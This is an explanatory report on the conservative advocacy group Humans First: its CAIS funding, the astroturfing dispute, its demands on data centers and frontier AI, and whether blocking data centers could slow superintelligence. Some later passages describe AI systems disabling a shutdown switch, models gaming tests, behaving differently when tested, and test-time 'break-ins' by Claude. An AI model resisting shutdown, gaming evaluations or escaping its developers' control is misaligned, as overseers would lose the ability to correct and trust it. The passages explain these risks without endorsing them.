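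CAIS then lent Humans First its start-up money. Ornstein told NBC News in March that the group would repay the loan with donations from individuals who cared about safe and beneficial AI. When Transformer asked in the summer, Kremer said the group had not yet repaid it and would increase its fundraising over the next several months to do so. She would not say how large the loan was. Humans First did not answer a question about other funders.

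The size of the loan matters because the group's spending must have grown. By early October it had hired at least half a dozen people and driven a bus through 27 states. CAIS, conservative donors or someone else may have paid for much of that. There may not be public accounts for some time, because an American nonprofit that started in January 2026 would normally have until at least May 2027 to file its first annual return. The public version of the return usually leaves out donors' names.

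If Humans First raised enough from its own supporters to repay CAIS, it could say that CAIS had only helped it get started. The loan would effectively be a gift if CAIS never asked for the money back.

Kremer denies any link to Moskovitz. She told the Washington Examiner in May that she did not know who he was, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. The published evidence shows no payment to Humans First from Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving, which is consistent with her claim about the group. But "several years" overstates the gap in his giving to CAIS, since the grants that Transformer counted ran until early 2024, about two years before she spoke.

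The grants still matter even if CAIS made the loan from another account, because money is interchangeable. More than $10 million from one donor must have helped CAIS reach the point where it could afford to found new groups. That donor paid for much of CAIS's work, although CAIS wrote on X in March, perhaps sincerely, that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose August article is the fullest account of how Humans First began. Transformer disclosed this in the article. The conflict of interest is less troubling because the article reported details unfavorable to the group, including the unpaid loan, Kremer's refusal to name the sum, and the grants to CAIS. Schachtel, who is hostile to all the organizations involved, names the same two CAIS employees as the incorporators.

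### The charge of astroturfing

Sacks accused AI critics of something close to astroturfing before Humans First existed. In November 2025, he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025).

Schachtel applied the idea to Humans First. He argues that effective altruists could not persuade conservatives to support regulation under their own name, so they built a group that seemed unconnected to them. His best evidence is the role of Zhang and Agarwal, who he says also set up a companion lobbying organization two months after the first incorporation. The website did not mention them. The group's early Instagram posts showed few ordinary people and many staff from organizations close to effective altruism.

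That fairly describes how Humans First started. A group that promised to put AI "in the hands of everyday people" should have named its founders on its website, but the founders did not keep CAIS's role secret. Ornstein described the incubation and the loan to NBC News in the same week as Sacks's post, and an organizer told a Spitfire News reporter about CAIS at the Manhattan meeting.

There is much less evidence for Schachtel's claim that the real purpose is censorship. He cites no proposal by Humans First to control what AI systems may say. The closest the group came that spring was supporting the Florida bill, which would have required a parent's permission for a child to have an account with a companion chatbot. Critics of such laws worry about privacy and free speech because companies would have to check everyone's age. But the bill came from DeSantis, and effective altruists did not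 need to trick Florida Republicans into supporting it.

Schachtel also has ties to one side of this dispute. He is a policy advisor to Innovation Council Action, whose sister organization, the Innovation Council, promotes Trump's plan for rapid AI development. Even so, most of his factual claims have held up.

In May the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer might be "the witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. It cited research by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, which counted $5.9 billion in spending by effective altruists over six years and half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms on their payroll. The spending total covers many causes, so it is weak evidence about Humans First. The hiring of Republicans is more relevant because CAIS did look for a Republican to reach other Republicans.

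Kremer replied that she was not for sale and accused her critics of taking money from AI companies. She later told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. This is plausible, but it does little to rebut the charge that she was an unwitting front. Her record is a better defense, because she had spent 17 years organizing conservatives against people she regarded as elites and did not need CAIS to make her distrust technology companies.

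Allen gave a similar answer, telling NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged", and adding that he had been working on the subject for years. Schachtel concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincere in their doubts about AI. He claims only that effective altruists "harvested" views they had not created.

The New Republic draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. A small group of effective altruists started an organization to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them, which the magazine calls coalition-building rather than deceit. That description fits the events after April better than those before. It also overstates the handover, since Humans First still owed CAIS money in the summer.

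Other AI safety groups courted conservatives more openly. On July 17, the day before the national protests, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Even people who object to that campaign know how much it plans to spend. Humans First could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of its loan and a list of its large donors.

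### Is Humans First really conservative?

In June the critics turned to the group's politics. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog that investigates nonprofits, noticed that the Humans First website's privacy policy mentioned Action Network, an online organizing platform that markets itself as a tool for building progressive power. Berrien argued in the Daily Wire article *Fake MAGA?* that a genuinely right-leaning organization would be unlikely to choose the platform or qualify to use it.

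The finding is real, but Humans First had a left-wing coalition until April, and its staff may have chosen the software then. Berrien also treats the group's description of itself as nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the nonpartisan label came first. His information about left-wing organizers comes from NBC's report in March, before the split.

Five days after the July rallies, Fox News reported in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats. The group's website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as the organizer of a protest outside Chicago. At a rally in Gilroy, California, people held signs against the immigration police. Curtis, writing for the conservative site Townhall, concluded that the group's claim to be conservative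 was "a lie" and that left-wing activists were behind the group.

Humans First had invited local groups to sign up, and some of those that did were on the left, including a Green Party chapter. Barron did not deny this. He told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that converting people into Republican voters had always been part of MAGA. The Green Party chapter's signing up does not mean that it ran the national group.

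The Green Party's involvement also weakens the charge of astroturfing. One of the Illinois organizers, the congressional candidate Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, said that ecological damage alone was reason enough to oppose data centers, so she would not have needed a secret donor to protest. The Innovation Council mocked the small crowds on X, and Fox News found footage of five thinly attended rallies, but small crowds are weak evidence of lavish funding. They suggest that Humans First had many local contacts but limited ability to mobilize anyone else.

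### The letter to the FBI

Some Republicans suspected a foreign government. On June 4, Representatives Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns against American AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Joyce and Latta lead subcommittees. They claimed that evidence "strongly suggests" such campaigns, with China as the main suspect (Gizmodo, 2026). Six days later, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sent a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026).

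The House letter relied on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, a group that campaigns for the energy industry. The reports describe funding relationships, similar messages and shared ideology, but E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* found that they do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Power the Future presents its own report mainly as an exposé of domestic targets, namely national environmental organizations and their billionaire donors.

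There is better evidence that China has tried to influence the debate. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the concerns were credible because OpenAI had published findings that actors linked to Chinese influence operations used its models to stoke fear about data centers. This is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show how many Americans were persuaded. According to the same article, Chinese influence cannot fully explain the opposition.

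None of this implicates Humans First. The House letter came two weeks before Axios reported the group's plans for a day of protest. The Dossier, the Washington Examiner and the Daily Wire all looked for outside influence on the group, and their accusations concern effective altruists and the American left, not China.

### The people who turned up

The local disputes over data centers are older than Humans First. Residents of Northern Virginia were fighting data centers about a decade before Zhang and Agarwal filed their papers, and residents of Imperial and Kenilworth had organized without the group's help. After talking to the Kenilworth protesters, Transformer's reporter concluded that Humans First was a vehicle for their activism rather than its cause.

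CAIS paid to start the national organization, and its staff helped choose the person who now leads it. The residents protested because of a building near their homes. CAIS's role does not make their protests fake, though questions about the loan remain. AI safety advocates recruited Kremer for her following, but she brought her own politics and replaced their nonpartisan project with a conservative one.

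Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism as a whole for spreading AI "doom", and that critics called these attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Humans First had faced the same suspicion despite Kremer's credentials. A source familiar with the administration told Axios in August that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House.

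## What the activists demand and why they oppose superintelligence

In May 2026, a month before it announced any protests, Humans First asked Trump to require AI companies to get government approval before releasing dangerous models. By the time its bus reached San Francisco in October, most of its demands were about data centers. Some of its founders and allies also oppose superintelligence, for reasons largely unrelated to electricity bills.

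### The 13-point charter

In a one-sentence summary of the group's charter, Al Bayan reports that the 13 points focus on protecting citizens' rights, keeping the location and construction of data centers under local control, and opposing the use of data centers for unconstitutional surveillance. The summary contains nothing about advanced AI. Humans First had prepared a web page on data centers by June that covers similar topics in more detail and adds complaints about secrecy and local resources.

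Local control is a central demand, but the activists describe it in two ways that would lead to different laws. Al Bayan reports a demand that companies not force projects on an area without the residents' approval. Kylie Jane Kremer complained in Utah about a lack of local input, and the web page defends a right to "fight for transparency, a fair deal, and protection of local resources". Residents would have input if they could speak at a hearing before the council votes, but requiring their approval would take something stronger, such as a local referendum. The difference mattered in Imperial, where the county supervisors approved the data center over the residents' objections.

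The group's main complaint about power and water is that companies take too much of both. Humans First wrote in *The Data Center Download*, an invitation to a briefing in Houston, that big technology companies were "taking Texas land, Texas water, and Texas power" with no accountability. The web page lists "hard caps" on water use, noise and pollution among local opponents' victories.

Electricity bills need a different remedy, because utilities usually recover the cost of new lines and power plants from all their customers. Regulators can set separate rates for data centers and make them pay for a new line even if they use less power than they promised. Tax breaks, which raise a similar question of who pays, apparently came up at the Utah stop, since KSL used the quotation "Should not be getting tax breaks" as a heading in its report.

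The web page makes a more specific complaint about secrecy, accusing AI companies of using "backroom deals, NDAs, and shell companies". An NDA, or nondisclosure agreement, can stop local officials from revealing what a developer has told them, sometimes including the name of the company that will use the building. A shell company lets the developer buy land without showing who is behind the purchase. Developers have a reason for this secrecy, since a farmer who learns that Google wants the field will ask for more money. But that reason no longer applies once the developer has secured the land. Requiring companies to publish their expected water and power use at that point, well before the first public hearing, would burden them little and would address one of the residents' best complaints.

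The charter's point about surveillance concerns how companies and agencies use a data center after it opens. AI can search more camera footage, location records and messages than any agency could hire people to review. Unconstitutional surveillance is already illegal, so the charter would add something only where the law is unclear or unenforced. For example, it is disputed whether an agency may buy people's location data from a broker when it would otherwise need a warrant.

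At a Humans First town hall in Manhattan in March, nearly everyone raised a hand when the organizers asked who was worried about mass surveillance, Spitfire News reported. But the organizers also spoke in favor of the Florida bill on children's chatbots, even though it would probably require age checks.

The web page lists seven risks of advanced AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. It connects all seven to data centers by describing AI systems now in training "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". But the position at the top of the page covers only the rights of communities and states. The group made its specific proposal about AI models in the letter to Trump.

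### The May letter

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's central request, which was for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. The signers and the White House disagreed about approval. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Some administration officials also supported testing, but they had backed away from giving the government the power to refuse approval. Bannon told Axios that the letter took the campaign to the "next level" because it called for both testing and approval.

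More than 60 people signed the letter, and about three dozen of them were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names several of the others, including Amy Kremer, Bannon, Brendan Steinhauser, Ryan Girdusky of the right-wing 1776 Project PAC, and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Jason Van Beek, one of a few signers who work on AI risk professionally, is at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for AI regulation for years.

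The signers' reasons were mostly about security. They warned that powerful models could endanger critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections and the military, and could help someone design a biological weapon. Criminals and propagandists were already using AI for cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, and the signers expected the next generation of models to be far more dangerous. They did not trust the companies to police themselves, and objected that some had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. Although pastors dominated the list, the arguments the press quoted were almost entirely secular.

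The signers compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which governments regulate strictly, but the two comparisons support different laws. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the letter requested something close to this for AI. Governments control nuclear material much earlier, before anyone can build a weapon with it. The equivalent for AI would be controlling chips and training, but the request that Axios quotes concerns only deployment.

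The comparison with aircraft has another weakness, which is that engineers know how much load a wing must bear and can test whether it does, while nobody has an equivalent standard for a frontier model. A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Mandatory approval could still be useful, because officials could refuse a model when the evidence of its safety was poor, but it would not give the public the assurance that an aircraft certificate does.

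More importantly for superintelligence, a lab could comply with the whole letter and still build one. It would need permission to release the system, not to train it or use it internally. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed over the summer happened during tests, which a rule about release would not directly cover. Most of the dangers in the letter also involve people misusing a model, which is easier to prevent at the point of sale than a model escaping its developers' control. (In June Trump signed a weaker order that invites companies to submit models for up to a month of vetting, according to 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.)

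The letter opens by thanking Trump for considering an order "to vet potentially dangerous frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models". The New Republic quotes these words but describes the letter as urging Trump to slow down data center construction. The mistake is understandable, since by July Humans First had become known for its campaign against data centers.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

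Some figures on the MAGA right had already supported a much stricter measure. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people far from MAGA politics, such as Prince Harry.

The prohibition would stay in force until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers also wrote that AI tools could bring great improvements in health and prosperity. A person can therefore sign the statement and still use a chatbot every day and want more medical AI and more of the computers it runs on.

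The statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how a government would measure public support, or how close to superintelligence a company could come before the ban applied. The last question is especially difficult because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A regulator would have to ban something that companies can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, and would probably ban some harmless systems as a result.

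The statement appeared before Humans First existed. Bannon's signature shows that he wanted to stop superintelligence before the group asked him to sign anything, but it does not commit the group to the same position. Nothing amounts to a ban in the charter, as Al Bayan describes it, or in the requests that the press quoted from the May letter.

### Objections to a superintelligence that works

Scientists mostly worry that a superintelligence would not do what its makers wanted, but much of the opposition on the MAGA right would remain even if it did.

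Joe Allen, who helped found Humans First and then quit over its split from the political left, objects to superintelligence on religious grounds. He wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023), a book against transhumanism with a foreword by Bannon. Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits by greatly extending life, connecting brains to computers, or copying minds into machines. Many expect superintelligence to make these things possible, and some would welcome machines as humanity's successors.

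Allen told Transformer that such beliefs are all too common among the leaders of Silicon Valley's AI boom. He thinks they should particularly worry Christians, because transhumanists claim that human invention can supersede God's creation. Christianity teaches that God made people in his own image, so their worth does not depend on how well they perform. If people are instead an early version that engineers can improve or replace, a more capable machine has a better claim to the future than they do. The charge of idolatry, which Fortune (2026) attributes to many religious Christians, makes some sense even for today's chatbots, since people already ask them for moral guidance and comfort.

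Christians build hospitals and wear glasses, so the argument has to distinguish healing human nature from trying to surpass it. Allen's word "supersede" suggests where he would draw the line, but that line would not be easy to apply. A brain implant that lets a paralyzed person type is clearly acceptable, while the same implant in a healthy person who wants to think faster probably isn't. A superintelligence that only looked for cancer drugs would be harder to place. The argument also depends partly on the builders' motives, and not everyone who works on advanced AI is a transhumanist.

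Allen is skeptical of claims about AI from all sides. He told Transformer that people had long since woken up to AI, and that the task now was to make them see the "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives" about it. This skepticism is unusual for someone who founded an organization with the Center for AI Safety, whose leaders take the risk of extinction very seriously, but it is consistent with his main objection, which does not depend on AI killing people.

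Amy Kremer objects to who would hold power. She told Transformer that the big technology companies had "built a moat around the White House" and were now buying off politicians down to the county commissions. Activists could never match their money, she said, "but what they cannot buy off is the people". The May letter raises the same objection, calling the heads of AI companies "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Bannon, who signed it, has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*.

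Superintelligence would make this old complaint about rich companies much more serious. Rulers and employers have always depended on large numbers of people to work, fight wars and carry out orders, and those people could refuse. A company or government with a superintelligence might not need them. Elections would offer little protection if the winners could no longer govern without the company's machines. This is a good argument whether a billionaire or a president controls the superintelligence, although Kremer and Bannon direct it almost entirely at the companies.

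The activists' remedy doesn't fit this complaint well, because if the companies have bought Washington, a federal agency that approves AI models could end up approving whatever they want. Humans First promoted a more direct answer in March, when it still had a left-wing coalition. At the Manhattan town hall, organizers presented a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, and from people who had invested more than $150 million in them, Spitfire News reported. The pledge might make it easier to pass a law on superintelligence, but it would not restrict any AI system by itself.

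Bannon also worries about job losses. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said few people had considered how many administrative, managerial and technology jobs for people under 30 would disappear. A year later, SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* connected the same fear to the letter. Liberals in the group's original audience shared this fear. A 20-year-old engineering student at the Manhattan town hall told Spitfire News that AI might take away entry-level jobs.

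Earlier machines took over some tasks but left people better than machines at the rest, and most workers who lost their jobs eventually found others. Optimists expect this to happen again, but superintelligence by definition exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. People could still find paid work if there were not enough computers to do everything, but their pay would depend on the price of computing. If an AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for 50 cents of electricity and chip time, few clients will pay the accountant $50 for it. Work that requires hands would last longer, at least until robots improved, and some people will always prefer a human teacher or priest.

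Neither the charter nor the letter would do much about this. Government testers can check whether a model helps with bioweapons, but a model that passes can still replace clerks. Fewer data centers might protect some wages for a time by keeping computing expensive. Humans First has not made that argument, which would be hard to reconcile with its description of itself as "pro-innovation".

### Loss of control and the panel in Berkeley

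According to The New Republic, Amy Kremer also warned that AI could "wipe us off the face of the planet" and said that no fight in her lifetime mattered more than the one over data centers. Organizers from the group's left-wing coalition had given the same warning about AI in Manhattan in March, before the change of leadership. Someone could cause such a catastrophe on purpose, for example by using AI to design a disease, or people could lose control of the AI itself.

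Some listeners may have found this fear hard to reconcile with Kremer's remarks at a panel discussion in Berkeley during the last days of the tour. According to Al Bayan, the only source for the remarks, she completely rejected the idea that AI systems could acquire souls or consciousness. She argued that attempts to give machines human qualities showed that some developers' digital lives lacked a spiritual dimension.

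Al Bayan does not name the event or the other panelists and reports no replies. The event may have been The Curve, an AI conference held in Berkeley that same weekend. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a guest's account of the conference, describes a few hundred attendees, including lab executives, safety activists, politicians and organizers. Kremer might have been invited to a gathering like that. Much of the conference took place under rules that kept speakers anonymous, so any replies might not have been publicly attributed.

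Many philosophers and scientists think that machine consciousness is at least possible, and there is no accepted test for it. Kremer's denial rests on her faith. But even if she is right about souls and consciousness, she still has good reason to fear losing control, because a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. A chess program, for example, beats every human player by choosing moves that lead to victory, even though it has no wish to win.

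The same holds for a program that works against the people in charge of it. Suppose engineers build a system that always picks the action most likely to complete its task. It estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and no chance if an operator switches it off. If it can disable the switch, it will, because that makes success more likely. This calculation doesn't involve any fear of death. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also works in Berkeley, makes the point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

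Engineers can try to make a system accept being switched off. Today's language models also differ from the simple maximizer in the example, because they learn from human writing and then from training that rewards following instructions. The argument therefore shows that a superintelligence could resist its operators because of the goals it has learned, but doesn't prove that it would. Engineers can't yet reliably check what goals a system has learned. Anthropic's judgment that the summer's break-ins were misaligned behavior doesn't depend on whether Claude has an inner life.

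People could also lose control without any single act of resistance. Pariser describes a panel on recursive self-improvement that opened with a scenario for 2027. At first, AI agents write most of a lab's code and humans design the experiments. By the middle of the year, the agents run most of the experiments and humans read summaries. By the end of the year, the agents decide what to study, including a growing share of the safety work. The tests stop being reliable because the models recognize and game them, and the human reviewers "stop saying no". Most people Pariser spoke with seemed to find this timeline believable. A friend at a major lab said the labs had plans for controlling their systems over the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

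At the conference, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner spoke about "minimum viable superintelligence", by which she meant AI that can handle text, images and other inputs, work by itself for long periods, and keep learning as it goes. It might still be bad at braiding a child's hair, but it would be much better than all humans at many things and could hand work to many copies of itself. None of these abilities requires consciousness. Toner guessed that such a system might arrive in five to ten years without any extraordinary breakthrough. She also thought it would suit large institutions such as governments and corporations, which is close to Kremer's worry about elites.

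Consciousness matters more for other questions, such as whether an AI system could have rights or whether it would be wrong to delete one. It also affects how bad it would be if machines replaced humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future of astonishing technology with nobody left to enjoy it, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If Kremer is right that machines can never be conscious, a world of only machines would be like that. Because of her view of souls, she has a stronger reason to oppose such a future than a transhumanist who thinks the machines would be happy.

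### From local consent to superintelligence

Al Bayan's headline says Trump's base opposes superintelligence, while Kylie Jane Kremer says Humans First is not against AI and wants host communities to benefit. These positions are compatible. Humans First told KSL that it wants American AI to deliver "a better life for everyday people", and a person can want that and still oppose a machine that exceeds humans at nearly everything. The group's tagline, "technology should serve humans ... not replace them", is consistent with both positions.

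The fear of extinction is harder to reconcile with the demand for a fair deal. Cheaper electricity and quieter cooling don't compensate for a data center that might contribute to everyone's death. A county could get everything Kylie Jane Kremer asked for in Utah and still host the training of a superintelligence. The table compares what the main demands would do if governments adopted them.

| Demand | Where it appears | Effect on data centers | Effect on superintelligence |
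|---|---|---|---|
| Local control over sites | Charter, web page | Moves some projects and stops others | None on what companies may build |
| Caps on water, noise and pollution | Web page | Raises costs and changes designs | None directly |
| An end to secret deals | Web page | Gives opponents more time | None directly |
| No unconstitutional surveillance | Charter | Limits one use of the buildings | None |
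| Approval before release | May letter | None directly | Restricts release but not training or internal use |
| Ban until it is safe and has public support | 2025 statement, signed by Bannon and Beck | None directly | Stops development while the ban lasts |

The first three would affect superintelligence only indirectly, if at all, by causing a shortage of computing power. The Future of Life Institute, not Humans First, makes the strictest demand in the table.

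This may be tactical, since a resident can win a zoning dispute in a few months and will then be more willing to listen to a warning about superintelligence. Cathy Latham's focus in Utah on the public's right to be heard fits this approach. So does Amy Kremer's announcement of the July protests, quoted by TechRadar, which attacked the "unchecked and unwanted expansion" of data centers. Someone who only wants the company to ask first could agree with that phrase. But people can protest a data center's water use without believing in existential risk, and allies who joined over a local building may leave once they have won.

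Consent is the strongest link between the two subjects. "You weren't asked", the title of the group's web page, applies both to a family with a new construction site next door and to billions of people whose lives a superintelligence could change or end. The 2025 statement's condition of strong public support rests on the same principle.

A county that refuses consent for a data center spares its residents the noise and the demand on their water, but not the risk from superintelligence, because the company needs only one other place to agree. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and some of them want the tax revenue.

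## Whether blocking data centers could slow superintelligence

A county's refusal to permit a data center would delay superintelligence only if it left fewer chips running than there would have been otherwise, the shortage slowed research at the frontier labs, and the slower research postponed superintelligence rather than just changing who builds it. There is decent evidence that AI research needs a lot of compute, but much less that refusing a permit reduces the supply.

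### From a refused permit to fewer chips

AI companies have many possible sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects, publicly announced since early 2021, for campuses that would each need over 100 megawatts. Some of these will never open, and little systematic evidence exists on how often a refused project reappears in another county, so it's hard to say how many refusals reduce total capacity rather than relocate it. Developers can also appeal a refusal, as the one in Imperial plans to do.

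Moving a planned data center abroad is harder than moving it elsewhere in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports on its *AI chips* data page that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Other governments would welcome the data centers, but American export controls cover the best chips, and a foreign site needs power too. A company could therefore get around a county's refusal much more easily than a national moratorium.

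Even if a building is lost for good, the chips meant for it may run elsewhere. If chip production limits the industry, blocking a building only changes where the chips run, but if buildings or power are the limit, the chips sit in warehouses. CoreWeave, the company building in Kenilworth, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips were therefore not piling up for lack of space at CoreWeave, at least.

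Owners can also put better chips into buildings they already have. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Newer chips often draw more electricity each, so in a building with a fixed power supply, total computing power rises by less than computing power per chip. But replacing chips rarely requires a permit that residents can fight.

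The effect of blocking a data center also depends on its size. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest AI data center, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. By November 6, a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center that residents stopped in Imperial would have had roughly a quarter of New Carlisle's power for computing, not counting electricity for cooling. Stopping it was a big local victory, but AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, so the project amounted to something like 1% of the total.

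### From fewer chips to slower research

If blocking data centers made compute scarce, the frontier labs would probably be among the last to run short. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest went to smaller AI companies, image and video generators, social media recommendation systems, and other uses. Scarcity would raise the price of compute, and the labs with the fastest-growing revenue could outbid everyone else.

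In the spring of 2026, Anthropic secured more computing power without needing any county's permission for a new building. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data center, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

This cushion is shrinking, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, blocking data centers would disrupt the labs' own plans more directly. The tactic would therefore work better around 2030 than it does now, which is late if superintelligence is as close as some activists fear.

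A lab that ran short of compute would have to choose between its customers and its research, since both use the same chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so labs probably face this choice already. They could raise prices instead of cutting research. But customers also pay for the next data center, so a lab can't neglect them for long. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, so outsiders may soon be able to see what labs choose.

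Companies can also train a frontier model with surprisingly little hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A hundred thousand chips, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, could do that many in about a month, and Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies therefore already own enough data centers to train most models like today's, and blocking new ones could affect only later models.

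Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to learn which training methods work best.

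How much this would slow a lab depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labor and a fifth less research compute, progress would be about 10% slower. The economist Li Gan similarly assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so losing a fifth of it would slow progress by about 11%. These exponents are assumptions, but reasonable ones, and they suggest that research would slow proportionally less than the cut in chips.

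Tadepalli's main argument is more favorable to the activists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing more of the work. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half. If so, even a lab with plenty of AI researchers would still have to wait for compute, and a shortage would slow its research when the activists would most want it slowed.

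### An illustration of the delay

Two trends allow a rough estimate of the delay. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Labs need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that capability = k × log(F) + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute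 needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This figure is very uncertain, because estimates from the three model families used ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

Suppose that opponents permanently eliminate a share s of all new capacity every quarter. The remaining capacity grows along the same curve but reaches each level 9 × log₂(1/(1−s)) months later. The table shows this delay as an illustration, not a forecast, and how long sixfold yearly efficiency gains would take to make up for the missing compute.

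| Share of new capacity lost | Growth in compute set back by | Efficiency gains make up the loss in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 4.6 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 9.3 months |

The calculation uses chips sold as a stand-in for data centers built, because the data on chips is better. It also assumes that both trends continue, that no blocked project is built later or elsewhere, and that the frontier labs lose the same share of capacity as everyone else. Most of these assumptions make the tactic look more effective than it is. The calculation also covers capacity worldwide, so if the United States keeps receiving 72% of the chips, Americans would have to block about 28% of their country's new capacity to remove a fifth of the world's.

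The table's last column could be too optimistic about efficiency. If better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need chips, a chip shortage slows both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as limited only by compute. In that model, a three-month setback in compute growth eventually sets algorithms back three months too, so the overall delay is the full three months. If efficiency kept improving at the same speed regardless of compute, it would reduce the delay to about one month. Losing a fifth of new capacity would then cause a delay of between one and three months.

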